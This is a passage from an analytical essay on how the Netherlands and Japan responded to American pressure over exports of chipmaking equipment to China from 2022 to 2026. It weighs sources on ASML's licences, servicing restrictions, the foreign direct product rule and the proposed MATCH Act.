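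Anonymous sources are much more reliable on whether a meeting took place than on why a government made a decision. Several people from different governments can confirm that officials met, handed over a folder or mentioned American parts, and reporters can sometimes check these details against a licence database. Only Rutte and a few ministers know what persuaded them, and everyone else has an interest in how the decision is explained. An American official may want credit for winning over an ally with good intelligence, while a Dutch official may want ASML or Beijing to believe that the government had no choice.

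### ASML's complaints and American inducements

In December 2022 Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, told NRC that "ASML has already sacrificed", and the company confirmed his remarks, Euronews reported. He said that American firms selling alternative technology had benefited from the EUV restriction, and that China accounted for 15 percent of ASML's sales but 25 to more than 30 percent of sales at American equipment makers. He also found it contradictory that American chipmakers could sell China their most advanced chips while ASML could sell it only older machines.

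Wennink had an obvious commercial interest. If American equipment makers depended more on China, as his figures suggest, they also had more to lose from the October rules, which supports Washington's claim that it had accepted costs before asking allies to do so. His complaint about 2019 is stronger. Van der Lugt likewise points out that when the Dutch stopped the EUV sale, American companies could still sell China their most advanced etching tools. Washington later argued that such supporting technology made ASML's immersion machines dangerous, because Chinese factories could use the two together to make advanced chips without EUV.

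Wennink also questioned the security case. He said that chips for purely military uses are usually ten to fifteen years old and that China could still buy the equipment to make them. Reiners agreed that most missiles do not need the latest chips, but thought Washington was more concerned about AI and powerful computers, which need advanced chips in vast quantities and can help to design weapons. Wennink's objection does little to answer that concern.

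The Dutch government wanted something for its cooperation. Micky Adriaansens, the economics minister, said that the Netherlands had its own economic interests, and Martinet reports that she wanted the United States to provide something substantial in return. No published text records what, if anything, it got. There are several candidates:

- The American restrictions of December 2022 on Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment probably helped to win over both allies, in CSIS's view.
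- Washington extended its own controls to etching tools, which the October 2022 list had left out. Van der Lugt says it did so only after Dutch companies complained, but she cites no source for this.
- American officials kept the understanding secret. CSIS credits the agreement to the administration's willingness to take allied concerns seriously, including this one.

The first two concessions would have reassured the allies that they were not simply handing business to Chinese or American competitors. Negotiators commonly trade such concessions, and an ally that accepts them still consents freely. The concessions also suggest that the Dutch had some bargaining power, as Schreinemacher had insisted to NRC.

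Van der Lugt makes a more serious allegation, that Washington "even put its support to Ukraine on the negotiation table". If American officials hinted that they might reduce that support, this was a grave threat to a European government in the first year of the war. She gives no source. According to IO+, she has also been a parliamentary candidate for Volt, whose members repeatedly challenged Schreinemacher over American influence. Kirby confirmed that Ukraine and chip technology were on the same agenda, but allied officials would have discussed Ukraine in January 2023 in any case. Without a participant's testimony, the allegation is too weak to support any conclusion about Dutch consent.

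### Requests to Japan

Raimondo telephoned Nishimura, Japan's trade minister, on 9 December 2022 and asked him to help restrict China's development of advanced chips. She appealed to the two countries' alliance and shared strategies against China, according to a report carried by the news platform Nordot. The report cites unnamed people familiar with the call and describes her request as probably the first at ministerial level. According to Choi's *US Requests Japan to Join Semiconductor Export Restrictions Against China*, the newspaper Sankei Shimbun also reported the call. Swanson dates American pressure on Tokyo to well before October, so lower-ranking officials had already been asking.

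Nishimura was receptive in public. In Washington in January 2023, he called it "absolutely imperative" to strengthen cooperation on export controls, as Orange Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. He cited rising military challenges from Beijing after then US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. He also wanted to work more closely with the United States to develop technologies with both civilian and military uses.

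The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* reports that by the end of March he was denying that Japan had coordinated its controls with the United States. It also reports that the controls followed months of American lobbying. The January speech is the better guide to his thinking about China, because in March he was trying to limit retaliation. But in January he was addressing an American audience, which gave him a reason to stress cooperation.

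Japan had a lot to lose from joining the controls. Chinese buyers supplied just over a quarter of Tokyo Electron's revenue, according to Asia Society's *Japan Must Tread Carefully in Lining Up With U.S. and Taiwan*, and officials were preparing for retaliatory tariffs. Clingendael Spectator nevertheless calls joining a "no-brainer" for Tokyo, because a ban on immersion machines would hurt ASML most and help Nikon keep up. That argument is doubtful even for Nikon. The same article says that Nikon sold 70 to 90 percent of its machines to Intel, was looking for new customers, and advertised its machines in China as free of American technology. A joint ban would close the Chinese market, where that advertisement was most valuable. It would also restrict Tokyo Electron, a much more important supplier to Chinese factories than Nikon.

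None of these accounts describes an American official threatening to deny Tokyo Electron key components, although Reiners notes that Washington could do so, as it could with ASML. Nor do they describe anything like the warning that Baazil and Koc report from Rutte's 2019 visit. American officials may have relied on persuasion in Tokyo, or journalists may have heard less about what they said there. CSIS reports that METI and the US Commerce Department also had a regular channel for work on export controls, the Japan–U.S. Commerce and Industry Partnership, where Japanese officials could negotiate details without a public confrontation.

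The Japanese officials who spoke anonymously to Reuters in July 2023 disliked the American method more than its aim. One felt "an odd discomfort" at Washington's decision to name China, and another asked what was gained by making someone lose face. The first also favoured forming a small group with the United States and the Netherlands to oversee chipmaking tools, which other countries might later join. An official who felt forced into the controls would have had little reason to want a permanent body to run them. Jim Lewis, a former American official who had met Japanese trade officials, believed that Tokyo was committed to curbing certain exports. These remarks come from only three officials and one American visitor, and may not represent the cabinet's view, but they suggest more agreement than reluctance.

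### Agreement about China and reliance on America

Reiners thinks that both governments fundamentally agreed with Washington that China was a security threat and that reducing its access to advanced technology was worthwhile. He also thinks the United States had the power to threaten them. The Dutch defence analysis of 2020 and Nishimura's speech make his account more plausible than pure coercion, but they do not show that either government would have restricted these machines without being asked.

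In her thesis, Van Veen traced the order of events through official documents and ministers' press interviews. She did not interview officials herself. She found that every change in Dutch policy followed an American change or request. She also accepts, largely from the ministers' own explanations, that they acted mostly out of concern for security. By security she means both the danger of Chinese weapons and the need to stay on good terms with the United States, which protects the Netherlands. Rutte made the second point in January 2023, when he called the Netherlands the most transatlantic country in the EU and linked this to the importance of American military power, which the invasion of Ukraine had made more obvious.

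If van Veen is right, the Dutch cabinet may well have judged for itself that the country's safety depended on pleasing Washington, so American pressure and Dutch security judgment would not be separate explanations. That would be a real Dutch decision about Dutch security, but it would be little evidence of whether immersion machines in China were dangerous. The Japanese government could have reasoned the same way, since Raimondo's request appealed to the alliance and Japan relied on American forces for defense against China, the country the controls would affect.

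This kind of reliance requires no threat, but it still matters under Buchanan and Keohane's test for voluntary consent, which depends on how much a country would lose by refusing. The Netherlands refused parts of the American request, including a rule that named China and, in June 2023, controls on ASML's older immersion machines. American protection continued after both refusals, but the Dutch never tested what would happen if they refused the whole request.

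## How both governments acted in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 American officials asked both governments to go well beyond their 2023 orders, and for most of the year both declined. Their conduct in 2024 and 2025 is better evidence of their motives than the original decision, because the American threat rose and fell several times while the chipmaking machines stayed much the same. If security was the motive, both should have kept tightening their controls throughout, whereas if they were responding to American pressure, they should have moved only when the Americans were about to act.

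### ASML's sales to China and the withdrawn licence

China accounted for 8 percent of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24 percent in the second and nearly half in the third, according to Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024). Chinese chipmakers were stocking up before the Dutch could stop deliveries. China imported $3.7 billion of lithography machines from July to November, a more than fivefold increase, according to Chinese customs data. The Dutch order took effect on 1 September, but ASML had licences to keep shipping some of its newest immersion machines to Chinese customers until January.

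Dutch officials had therefore reviewed and approved these sales. They may have judged the particular buyers harmless, or been unwilling to break contracts ASML had signed before the order. Either way, they did not treat every advanced machine in China as a serious danger.

ASML's sales to China stayed high after the deadline. The company had warned Chinese customers not to expect its newest immersion machines from 2024 on, but Bloomberg Law's *ASML's China Sales Surge Highlights Risk of Tighter US Curbs* (2024) reports that China again supplied nearly half of its revenue in the second quarter of that year. Most of that money must have come from less advanced machines, which the Dutch order did not cover. Wennink had told investors in October 2023 that the new curbs would affect at most 15 percent of ASML's sales in China. The order thus cost the company little in its first year, and a government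 needs less conviction to adopt a control when the cost is low.

Around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's export licence for two of its newest models. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Washington had requested the move. They said Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Dutch government about the shipments late in the year, and Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. American officials then asked the company to halt scheduled deliveries immediately, and it cancelled a limited number.

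ASML confirmed the revocation and mentioned recent talks with the American government about the scope of US rules, but did not link the talks to the revocation. A member of the Tweede Kamer asked the new trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, whether the Americans had requested the withdrawal and what they had offered for it. He replied that the Netherlands had regular contact with partners and that he would not discuss what they said (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk*, 2024). He also declined to confirm that the government had revoked any licence, even though ASML had already announced the revocation, so his silence about the Americans is not evidence either way. Bloomberg's account is probably right, since it is detailed and fits what ASML disclosed, but no government has confirmed it.

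If this account is right, the episode supports the view that the Dutch acted under American pressure. The Dutch government had assessed these sales and allowed them, then changed its mind after a call from the White House. Dutch officials also referred the Americans to ASML, which suggests they would have preferred the company to make the decision.

The one good argument for the security reading is that in 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7 nanometre processor, which Bloomberg reported SMIC had made with ASML's immersion machines. That would be a sound reason to reconsider a licence, and van Leeuwen told parliament that officials can revise an earlier assessment. But he did not say they had done so, and the licence had only weeks left to run, so the Dutch lost very little by giving in.

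### The request to stop servicing machines

In 2024, the United States asked both governments to go further. Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, reports that Washington asked Japan in early March to widen its equipment controls. In April, Washington sent a delegation to the Netherlands that included Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. The Americans wanted the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls applied. Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China* reports that Estevez visited both countries as part of an effort to expand the 2023 understanding.

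The buying rush had put many more machines in Chinese factories, and export controls could not remove them. But without constant maintenance, lithography machines soon lose the precision that chipmaking demands, so a ban on servicing would have undone part of the rush's effect. It would also have put ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restriction as American companies, whose engineers had needed a licence for such work since October 2022.

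In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry clarified that ASML must have a licence to send spare parts and software updates for machines on the control list, including machines it had already sold. AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* reports that the ministry also indicated it planned no further limits on servicing. Less than two weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the government intended to let some of ASML's licences for servicing and parts lapse.

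Laurens Dassen of Volt asked the trade minister, by then Reinette Klever, whether that was true. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024), she answered that a licence requirement does not mean the government has stopped granting licences, and that officials assess each application by the goods, the stated use and the user. She said she shared her partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, but that every country makes its own assessment. She would not say what the Americans had asked for or offered.

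A machine already installed in an advanced factory is as dangerous as a new one of the same model, so a government that believed this should want to stop both sales and maintenance. The Dutch refused to adopt a general ban, but they might still have achieved much the same result by rejecting applications for parts, a possibility Klever's answer left open. Licensing would also have suited a reluctant government, which could cite the control in response to complaints from Washington and still approve applications under pressure from ASML.

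### The warning of July 2024

In mid-July 2024 Washington told its allies that it was considering the most severe trade restrictions available if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML continued to give China access to advanced chip technology. The Daily Star's *US considers China chip crackdown* identifies the measure as the foreign direct product rule, which would have given American officials a say over machines built in Japan and the Netherlands. Accounts of 2024 agree that there was an explicit threat, while accounts of the talks before the 2023 understanding disagree about whether there was one. Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals*, calls the threat a "hardball negotiation tactic" meant to push the allies into adopting their own curbs, and reports that both countries regarded it as draconian overreach.

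The threat lasted about two weeks. On 31 July, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported that the administration was preparing to exempt both countries' equipment makers. Reuters' *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* reported the same from two sources, who said South Korea would also be exempt. Shares in ASML and Tokyo Electron jumped. Hawkins writes that by late November, Tokyo and The Hague had "shown little interest in aligning" with Biden's officials before Donald Trump returned to office.

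This refusal does not prove the allies' independence, because for most of those months they had good reason to think that refusing would have no consequences for them. It is better evidence that they were not convinced the extra controls were worth having. With the threat largely gone, a government that wanted the controls could still have adopted them, and neither did so on the scale Washington wanted. The coming election is a partial excuse, since even a convinced government might have held back a concession until it knew who would be asking for the next one.

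Japan also seems to have persuaded the Biden administration not to impose a restriction on American companies. Biden's officials seriously considered barring ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory chip maker, from buying American technology. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) reports that they dropped the idea because Japan opposed it. CXMT was trying to develop the kind of memory that AI processors need, so it was a major concern in the American security case for export controls.

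Japan's reasons are not on record, but its toolmakers stood to gain from a milder American policy. When Bloomberg reported in November that the new rules would leave out CXMT and exempt Japanese exports, shares in Tokyo Electron rose by as much as 10 percent, and those of Kokusai Electric, a smaller toolmaker, by 23 percent. If the account is accurate, Japan had more influence over American policy than the pressure reading implies and was less worried about Chinese memory chips than the security reading implies.

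### The Dutch amendment of September 2024

While it was resisting the broader American requests, the Dutch government adopted one new control. On 6 September 2024 it added two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which its first order had left out.

Washington had already restricted both models in October 2023 by setting a zero threshold for American parts, so ASML needed American licences to ship them from Veldhoven to advanced Chinese factories. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* reports that Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, while ASML struggled with separate requirements in two countries. The zero threshold does not apply to machines that the exporting country has listed itself, so the amendment returned the licensing decision to The Hague. ASML called this "a technical change" and expected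 no effect on its finances.

Officials made the change by adding a second lithography entry for machines with an alignment figure between 1.50 nanometres (the limit in the first order) and 2.40 nanometres. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), these machines can also help make advanced chips with important military uses. The ministry expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that.

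Klever said she had made the decision "for reasons of security", because technological advances had increased the risk of exporting this equipment. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) adds that buyers can combine the machines with technology from other countries to make advanced chips. Huawei's phone gives that explanation some weight, since it appeared after the Dutch had written their first order. But Washington had restricted the same machines in October 2023, eleven months before the Dutch did.

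The timing of the order suggests a different motive. The 2023 order came with two months' notice, but this one took effect the day after publication, to avoid considerable disadvantages for the industry, according to its explanatory note. A new restriction does not normally help a company by taking effect sooner, but this one could help ASML because it replaced an American requirement with a Dutch one.

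When American law already blocks the sale of a machine, a government has reason to list it whether or not it is convinced of the danger, because listing recovers control of the licence. The amendment is therefore good evidence of how much the Dutch wanted to make the decision themselves, but almost no evidence of what they thought of the danger. It also cannot count as acceptance of the American rule, since its immediate effect was to remove Dutch exports from that rule. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government was trying to take the initiative gradually instead of following the United States.

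Klever's answers to parliament a month later did little to settle the matter. Two members of GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of green and labour parties, asked which further restrictions Washington wanted and whether American companies would profit from them. She replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen* (2024), that the Netherlands takes its own decisions on grounds of national security. When members of the liberal VVD asked what part the United States had played, she said only that the government had intensive contacts with countries inside and outside the EU, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024). In the same answers, she insisted that the policy served to control exports, not to restrict them. It is odd to stress this about a machine that supposedly threatens national security, unless she expected to approve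 most of the sales.

The Dutch control most likely to have been adopted without an American demand came on 18 October 2024. Klever (2024), in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, told parliament that exporters would need licences for a further group of sensitive technologies. Her main reason was national security, but she added that the measure could preserve a level playing field because other countries had announced or adopted similar ones.

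Several governments had evidently worked on the measure together. The title of the American counterpart, issued six weeks earlier, refers to controls "implemented by international partners", and both countries' lists contain an entry numbered 3B903. None of the accounts of American pressure mentions these technologies, so the measure gives some support to the security explanation. But few Dutch companies sold the goods, and the government gave up much less than it would have by blocking the servicing of ASML's machines.

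### The American exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States carried out its threat to extend the foreign direct product rule, but exempted the countries it had threatened. The extension covered certain advanced machines going to China and a wider range of equipment going to particular Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it extended the rule because Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign equipment that depended on American technology. On the same day, according to CSIS, the United States added 140 companies to its list of restricted firms.

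Under the first of these rules, if no Chinese company owns the exporter, whether it needs an American licence depends on where it ships the machine from.

| Country the machine ships from | American licence needed? | How that could change |
|---|---|---|
| On the exempt list, such as Japan or the Netherlands | No | Washington removes the country from the list |
| Not on the list, but with equivalent controls | No | The country drops its controls |
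| Not on the list and without equivalent controls, such as South Korea | Yes | The country adopts equivalent controls |

A country in the last row has a clear incentive to adopt the controls. Its companies face a licence requirement either way, and refusing would mainly mean giving up authority over the licences.

The reward for Japan and the Netherlands was less direct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists both among 33 exempt countries and attaches no condition to any of them. The bureau says it exempted these countries because they belong to multilateral export control bodies and have the legal authority to control the equipment. That cannot be the whole explanation, since South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but was not exempted, although Reuters' sources had expected it to be.

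In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, The Asia Group expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce related controls of their own within days or weeks, "in exchange for carve-outs". Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out that Washington could take an exemption away, for example from Germany, which had resisted alignment. Rhodium considers the exemption merely symbolic for allies that make no chipmaking equipment, a group that includes many of the 33 exempt countries.

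Even with the exemption, a Dutch or Japanese company may need an American licence to sell one category of equipment to the named Chinese companies if it ships from a factory in a country outside the group the United States trusts most. The allies kept authority mainly over goods leaving their own territory.

The allies also had bargaining power. Gregory Allen of CSIS, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, describes other governments, "particularly Japan and the Netherlands", as one of three groups with which the rules had to be negotiated. The text of the rules also suggests a weakness in Washington's position. If a foreign machine that needs no American licence does the same job as a controlled one, officials will generally consider applications to supply the named companies case by case. If an exempt ally kept selling, American companies could therefore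 argue that they should be allowed to sell too, and the restriction would begin to weaken. When Hawkins wrote in November, it was unclear whether either ally would ever restrict the companies that Washington was about to list.

The allies obtained an exemption without publicly agreeing to the toughest American demands, which would be surprising if Washington could dictate terms. But the exemption also made it harder to infer their motives from the controls they adopted next, because a government would have tightened its controls whether it believed in them or only wanted to stay on the list.

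### The Dutch additions of 2025 and the EU list

Klever signed the next Dutch extension on 13 January 2025, six weeks after the American rule and a week before Trump's inauguration. It took effect on 1 April. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) adds these items:

- two kinds of machine for cleaning wafers or stripping unwanted material from them;
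- seven more kinds of deposition machine;
- upgrades that let a controlled immersion machine process at least 1 percent more wafers an hour;
- systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, or measure alignment to within half a nanometre;
- software that predicts and corrects how a pattern will print on the wafer.

The upgrades matter for the dispute over servicing because they go into machines that factories already have. ASML now needed a licence to make an installed scanner faster, but the order did not forbid its engineers from keeping it running.

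According to the explanatory note, the ministry updated the list based on the latest technical insights, and uncontrolled exports of the equipment could endanger public security. The note does not mention the American rule. Security concerns could plausibly explain the new items, since a factory needs inspection and deposition machines as well as lithography to make advanced chips. But the ministry gave companies eleven weeks to prepare, longer than in 2023, and the extension came roughly when The Asia Group had expected the Dutch to give something in return for their exemption. The timing fits American pressure better as an explanation, though Dutch and American officials may also have drafted their lists together during 2024, with Washington publishing first.

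The Asia Group expected Japan to add items to its control list on the same terms. Japan's 2023 list already covered every modern immersion machine, so the American zero threshold did not apply to Nikon's exports and Japan had not needed anything like the Dutch amendment of September 2024. Japan had less licensing authority to regain than the Dutch, but it would lose just as much if Washington cancelled the exemption. Additions made in return for the exemption would be evidence that Tokyo valued it, but little evidence of how dangerous Tokyo thought the equipment was.

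The EU, more than the United States, prompted the last Dutch change of this period. In September 2025 the European Commission revised the EU list of civilian goods with military uses, and the revision took effect on 15 November. The revised list included the equipment from the 2023 Dutch order, so the Dutch removed those entries from their national list, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) records. They withdrew the October 2024 order because every item in it was now on the EU list. Dutch customs officials converted existing licences automatically.

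All EU members must now require a licence to export ASML's newest immersion machines, a change the Dutch cabinet had planned to seek since 2023. The cabinet can no longer drop the requirement on its own, though it still decides on each Dutch licence. If it had adopted the 2023 controls only to satisfy Washington, it would have had reason to keep them on a national list, where it could quietly remove them later. Its plan therefore suggests that the Dutch meant the controls to last, but the evidence is modest because the Commission made the change and a common rule also protects ASML from the complaint that the Netherlands alone is closing its market to China.

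The two older immersion machines and the items added in January 2025 stayed on the Dutch national list. Other EU governments may have been unwilling to adopt these controls, or the EU may just have been slower to update its list. They are the controls that followed American action most closely, and the Dutch can still repeal them without EU approval. If the United States dropped its own version, the Dutch decision to keep or repeal them would show much more clearly than anything that happened in 2024 whether the Dutch government believes in them.

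### Servicing and the Trump administration

In February 2025, Hawkins and colleagues first reported a claim by two senior Biden officials that they had reached a handshake agreement with The Hague to limit maintenance of equipment in China, and that the Dutch backed away after Trump won the election. The officials had an interest in portraying their diplomacy as nearly successful, and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. If their account is true, the Dutch had been more willing to limit servicing than Klever's answers to parliament suggested.

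Neither reading explains this reversal well. The machines in Chinese factories were no less dangerous after the American election, so a government acting on its own view of the danger should have gone ahead. A government acting from fear should also have gone ahead, and quickly, because Trump's first administration had led the campaign against the EUV sale and, according to Baazil and Koc, had threatened to cut off American parts. Bargaining explains the reversal better, because a concession to an outgoing president earns little gratitude from his successor, who may take it for granted and ask for another. The Dutch may have thought a limit on servicing sensible and still have preferred to hold it back until they could get something for it.

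Hawkins and colleagues report that Trump's officials met their Dutch and Japanese counterparts to discuss stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers from maintaining equipment in China. The new administration also took up several priorities that Biden's team had passed on, including the restriction on CXMT that Japan had opposed. Some officials wanted tighter limits on SMIC. Biden had blocked shipments to some of its factories but allowed case-by-case review for others, and these officials worried that equipment sold to the others would end up in the blocked factories. Shares in Tokyo Electron fell 4.4 percent on the news.

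The United States kept making the demand after the presidency passed to the other party, so the allies could no longer expect it to go away if they waited. In 2026 some members of Congress tried to settle the question by law with the MATCH Act.

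## The MATCH Act and Dutch opposition in 2026

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and senators introduced a companion bill the same month. The act would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If a government did not, American officials would have to apply the controls directly to that country's companies. The Biden administration threatened something similar in July 2024 but backed down within about two weeks, an option the bill would remove.

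### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, assigns the work to the secretary of state and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, with deadlines that run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Deadline | What the officials must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Open talks with every ally that makes the equipment |
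| 60 days | List the equipment and the Chinese factories the law covers |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks, on possible incentives, and on which allies have not acted |
| 150 days | Certify that all the allies have adopted the controls, or name those that have not and extend American controls to them |
| 240 days | Do the same, if they have used a single extension of up to 90 days |

The extension is available only if allied governments are already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. In 2023, Japan's order took effect 177 days after the January understanding and the Dutch order 217 days after it, so both governments would have missed a 150-day deadline for a much smaller set of controls.

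For each country they named, officials would have to refuse licences to sell its listed equipment almost anywhere in China. They could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the machines, or by restricting what a foreign company may do with "essential components" that already fall under American law. The second method resembles the warning about American lasers that Baazil and Koc say Rutte received in 2019, but is easier to carry out because ASML could keep building machines for customers outside China.

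The bill covers every immersion DUV machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Dutch list separates newer machines from older ones by overlay, or alignment accuracy, but the bill does not allow that distinction. It also covers any other equipment that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The original text also named tools for etching at very low temperatures, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban on them.

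Stricter rules would apply to particular factories, including any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips and every plant of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever the plant makes. SMIC's older plants, which could still buy general-purpose machines under the October 2022 rules, would lose that access. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt.

The definition of servicing is equally broad and includes repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. It would cover an engineer in Veldhoven talking a SMIC technician through a fault by telephone. The original text required officials to refuse permission for all such work at the covered factories.

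An ally that adopted the controls could get the American ones lifted. If it later weakened its controls, US officials would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of establishing that it had done so. An ally therefore couldn't escape the controls by withdrawing its agreement while the law was in force. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

### The sponsors' argument about fairness

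The sponsors argue in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the machines support China's military modernisation and that uniform controls serve the allies' "collective national security". An endorsement published by the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) argues that America cannot keep its lead in AI chips unless its friends are "on the same page". Andy Kim, a Democratic sponsor, told Manufacturing Dive that the bill would use diplomacy to build a common approach and level "the competitive landscape".

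The complaint about competition has a factual basis, because ASML and Tokyo Electron still service tools in advanced Chinese factories and their American counterparts are not allowed to. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, this work can provide up to a quarter of an allied company's income.

The strength of the complaint depends on the company. Tokyo Electron sells deposition and etching tools in competition with Applied Materials and Lam, so it can win customers that American law forced them to give up. If the Japanese government agrees that these factories are dangerous, it is hard to see why its companies should profit from American restraint. ASML has no American rival in lithography, and repairing its own scanners takes no work from an American company. Restrictions have also fallen harder on ASML than on American companies, as Wennink complained in 2022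 about the restriction on EUV.

According to ChinaTalk, the sponsors' grievance is that Washington handcuffed its own companies "under the assumption that our allies would follow suit". The United States chose to take that risk. This gives Washington a good reason to ask the allies to share the burden, and perhaps a reason to resent them if they promised to and did not. On Simmons's account of legitimacy, it would not give Washington a right to command them.

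The effect of a servicing ban is uncertain. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without the manufacturers' help. But ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and they could go to work for Chinese chip factories. Parts would be harder to replace, since a lithography machine regularly needs a new laser, though a Beijing company might be able to supply one. ChinaTalk expects the bill to have a substantive effect without stopping production at China's advanced factories.

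### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act, and in July the Senate's managers planned to put it into the annual defence bill together with two measures on AI chips (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Including the Act in the defence bill matters because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who objected to the Act would have to veto the whole package. The White House opposed all three measures in late August, when Semafor reported that three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to include them.

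The bill gained support in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, attributes this to reports, unrelated to lithography, linking Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed.

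Congress had not voted on the bill as of 7 December. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that a vote was due later that month, before the Republicans lose their majorities. If the bill became law in the last days of December, the allies would have until the end of May 2027. A delay into January would not necessarily stop the bill, because Democrats also sponsor it and Senator Elizabeth Warren supports all three measures.

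The bill's terms on servicing are unclear. Faisal writes that negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement for American permission, but three days later Darroch still described the bill as barring ASML from servicing machines it had already sold. If the ban was replaced, ASML might keep some of the servicing work, but it would have to ask the Commerce Department for permission.

### The Dutch response

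The Dutch government's first statements were restrained. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, told parliament on 12 May that the cabinet viewed the bill "with concern" and that members of Congress had to decide their own position on it. He also disclosed that he, the prime minister and the foreign minister had raised their objections during the Dutch king and queen's visit to the United States (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*).

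He objected to extraterritorial law as such, since each country is responsible for its own export controls, and to the breadth of the measures, which could reduce chip equipment companies' sales and weaken their market position. He contrasted the bill with the Dutch approach, which he called "surgical". Citing EU law, he repeated his predecessors' position that Dutch controls are country-neutral and not export bans.

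The two governments differ most on that last point. Refusing every Chinese application would change far more than adding more immersion machines to the Dutch list. EU law may be less of an obstacle to such a policy than Sjoerdsma implied, because the bill accepts any allied policy with "the same practical effect". A country-neutral Dutch rule could qualify if Dutch officials turned down the Chinese applications, as they have done with EUV machines since 2019.

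Van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June and met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. It was the second such trip by Dutch cabinet members in a short time, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes him as mainly irritated afterwards. Digital Pakistan quotes him as calling it "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress.

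The same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI and aims to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Darroch reports that the cabinet hoped this would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. Joining showed goodwill and required the Netherlands to give up much less than limiting ASML's servicing would have.

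The Dutch government's tone had hardened by November. Referring to the principle that each country sets its own export rules, a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that "extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners", in a statement that Stanciuc quotes. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma said in a parliamentary debate on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far".

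Sjoerdsma also sought support in Europe. *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that, after a meeting in Brussels on 30 November, he said large EU countries and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported his resistance to the bill. It is less clear what they would do if Congress passed it. In his answers to parliament of 15 June, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), he had noted that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he declined to speculate about using any of them.

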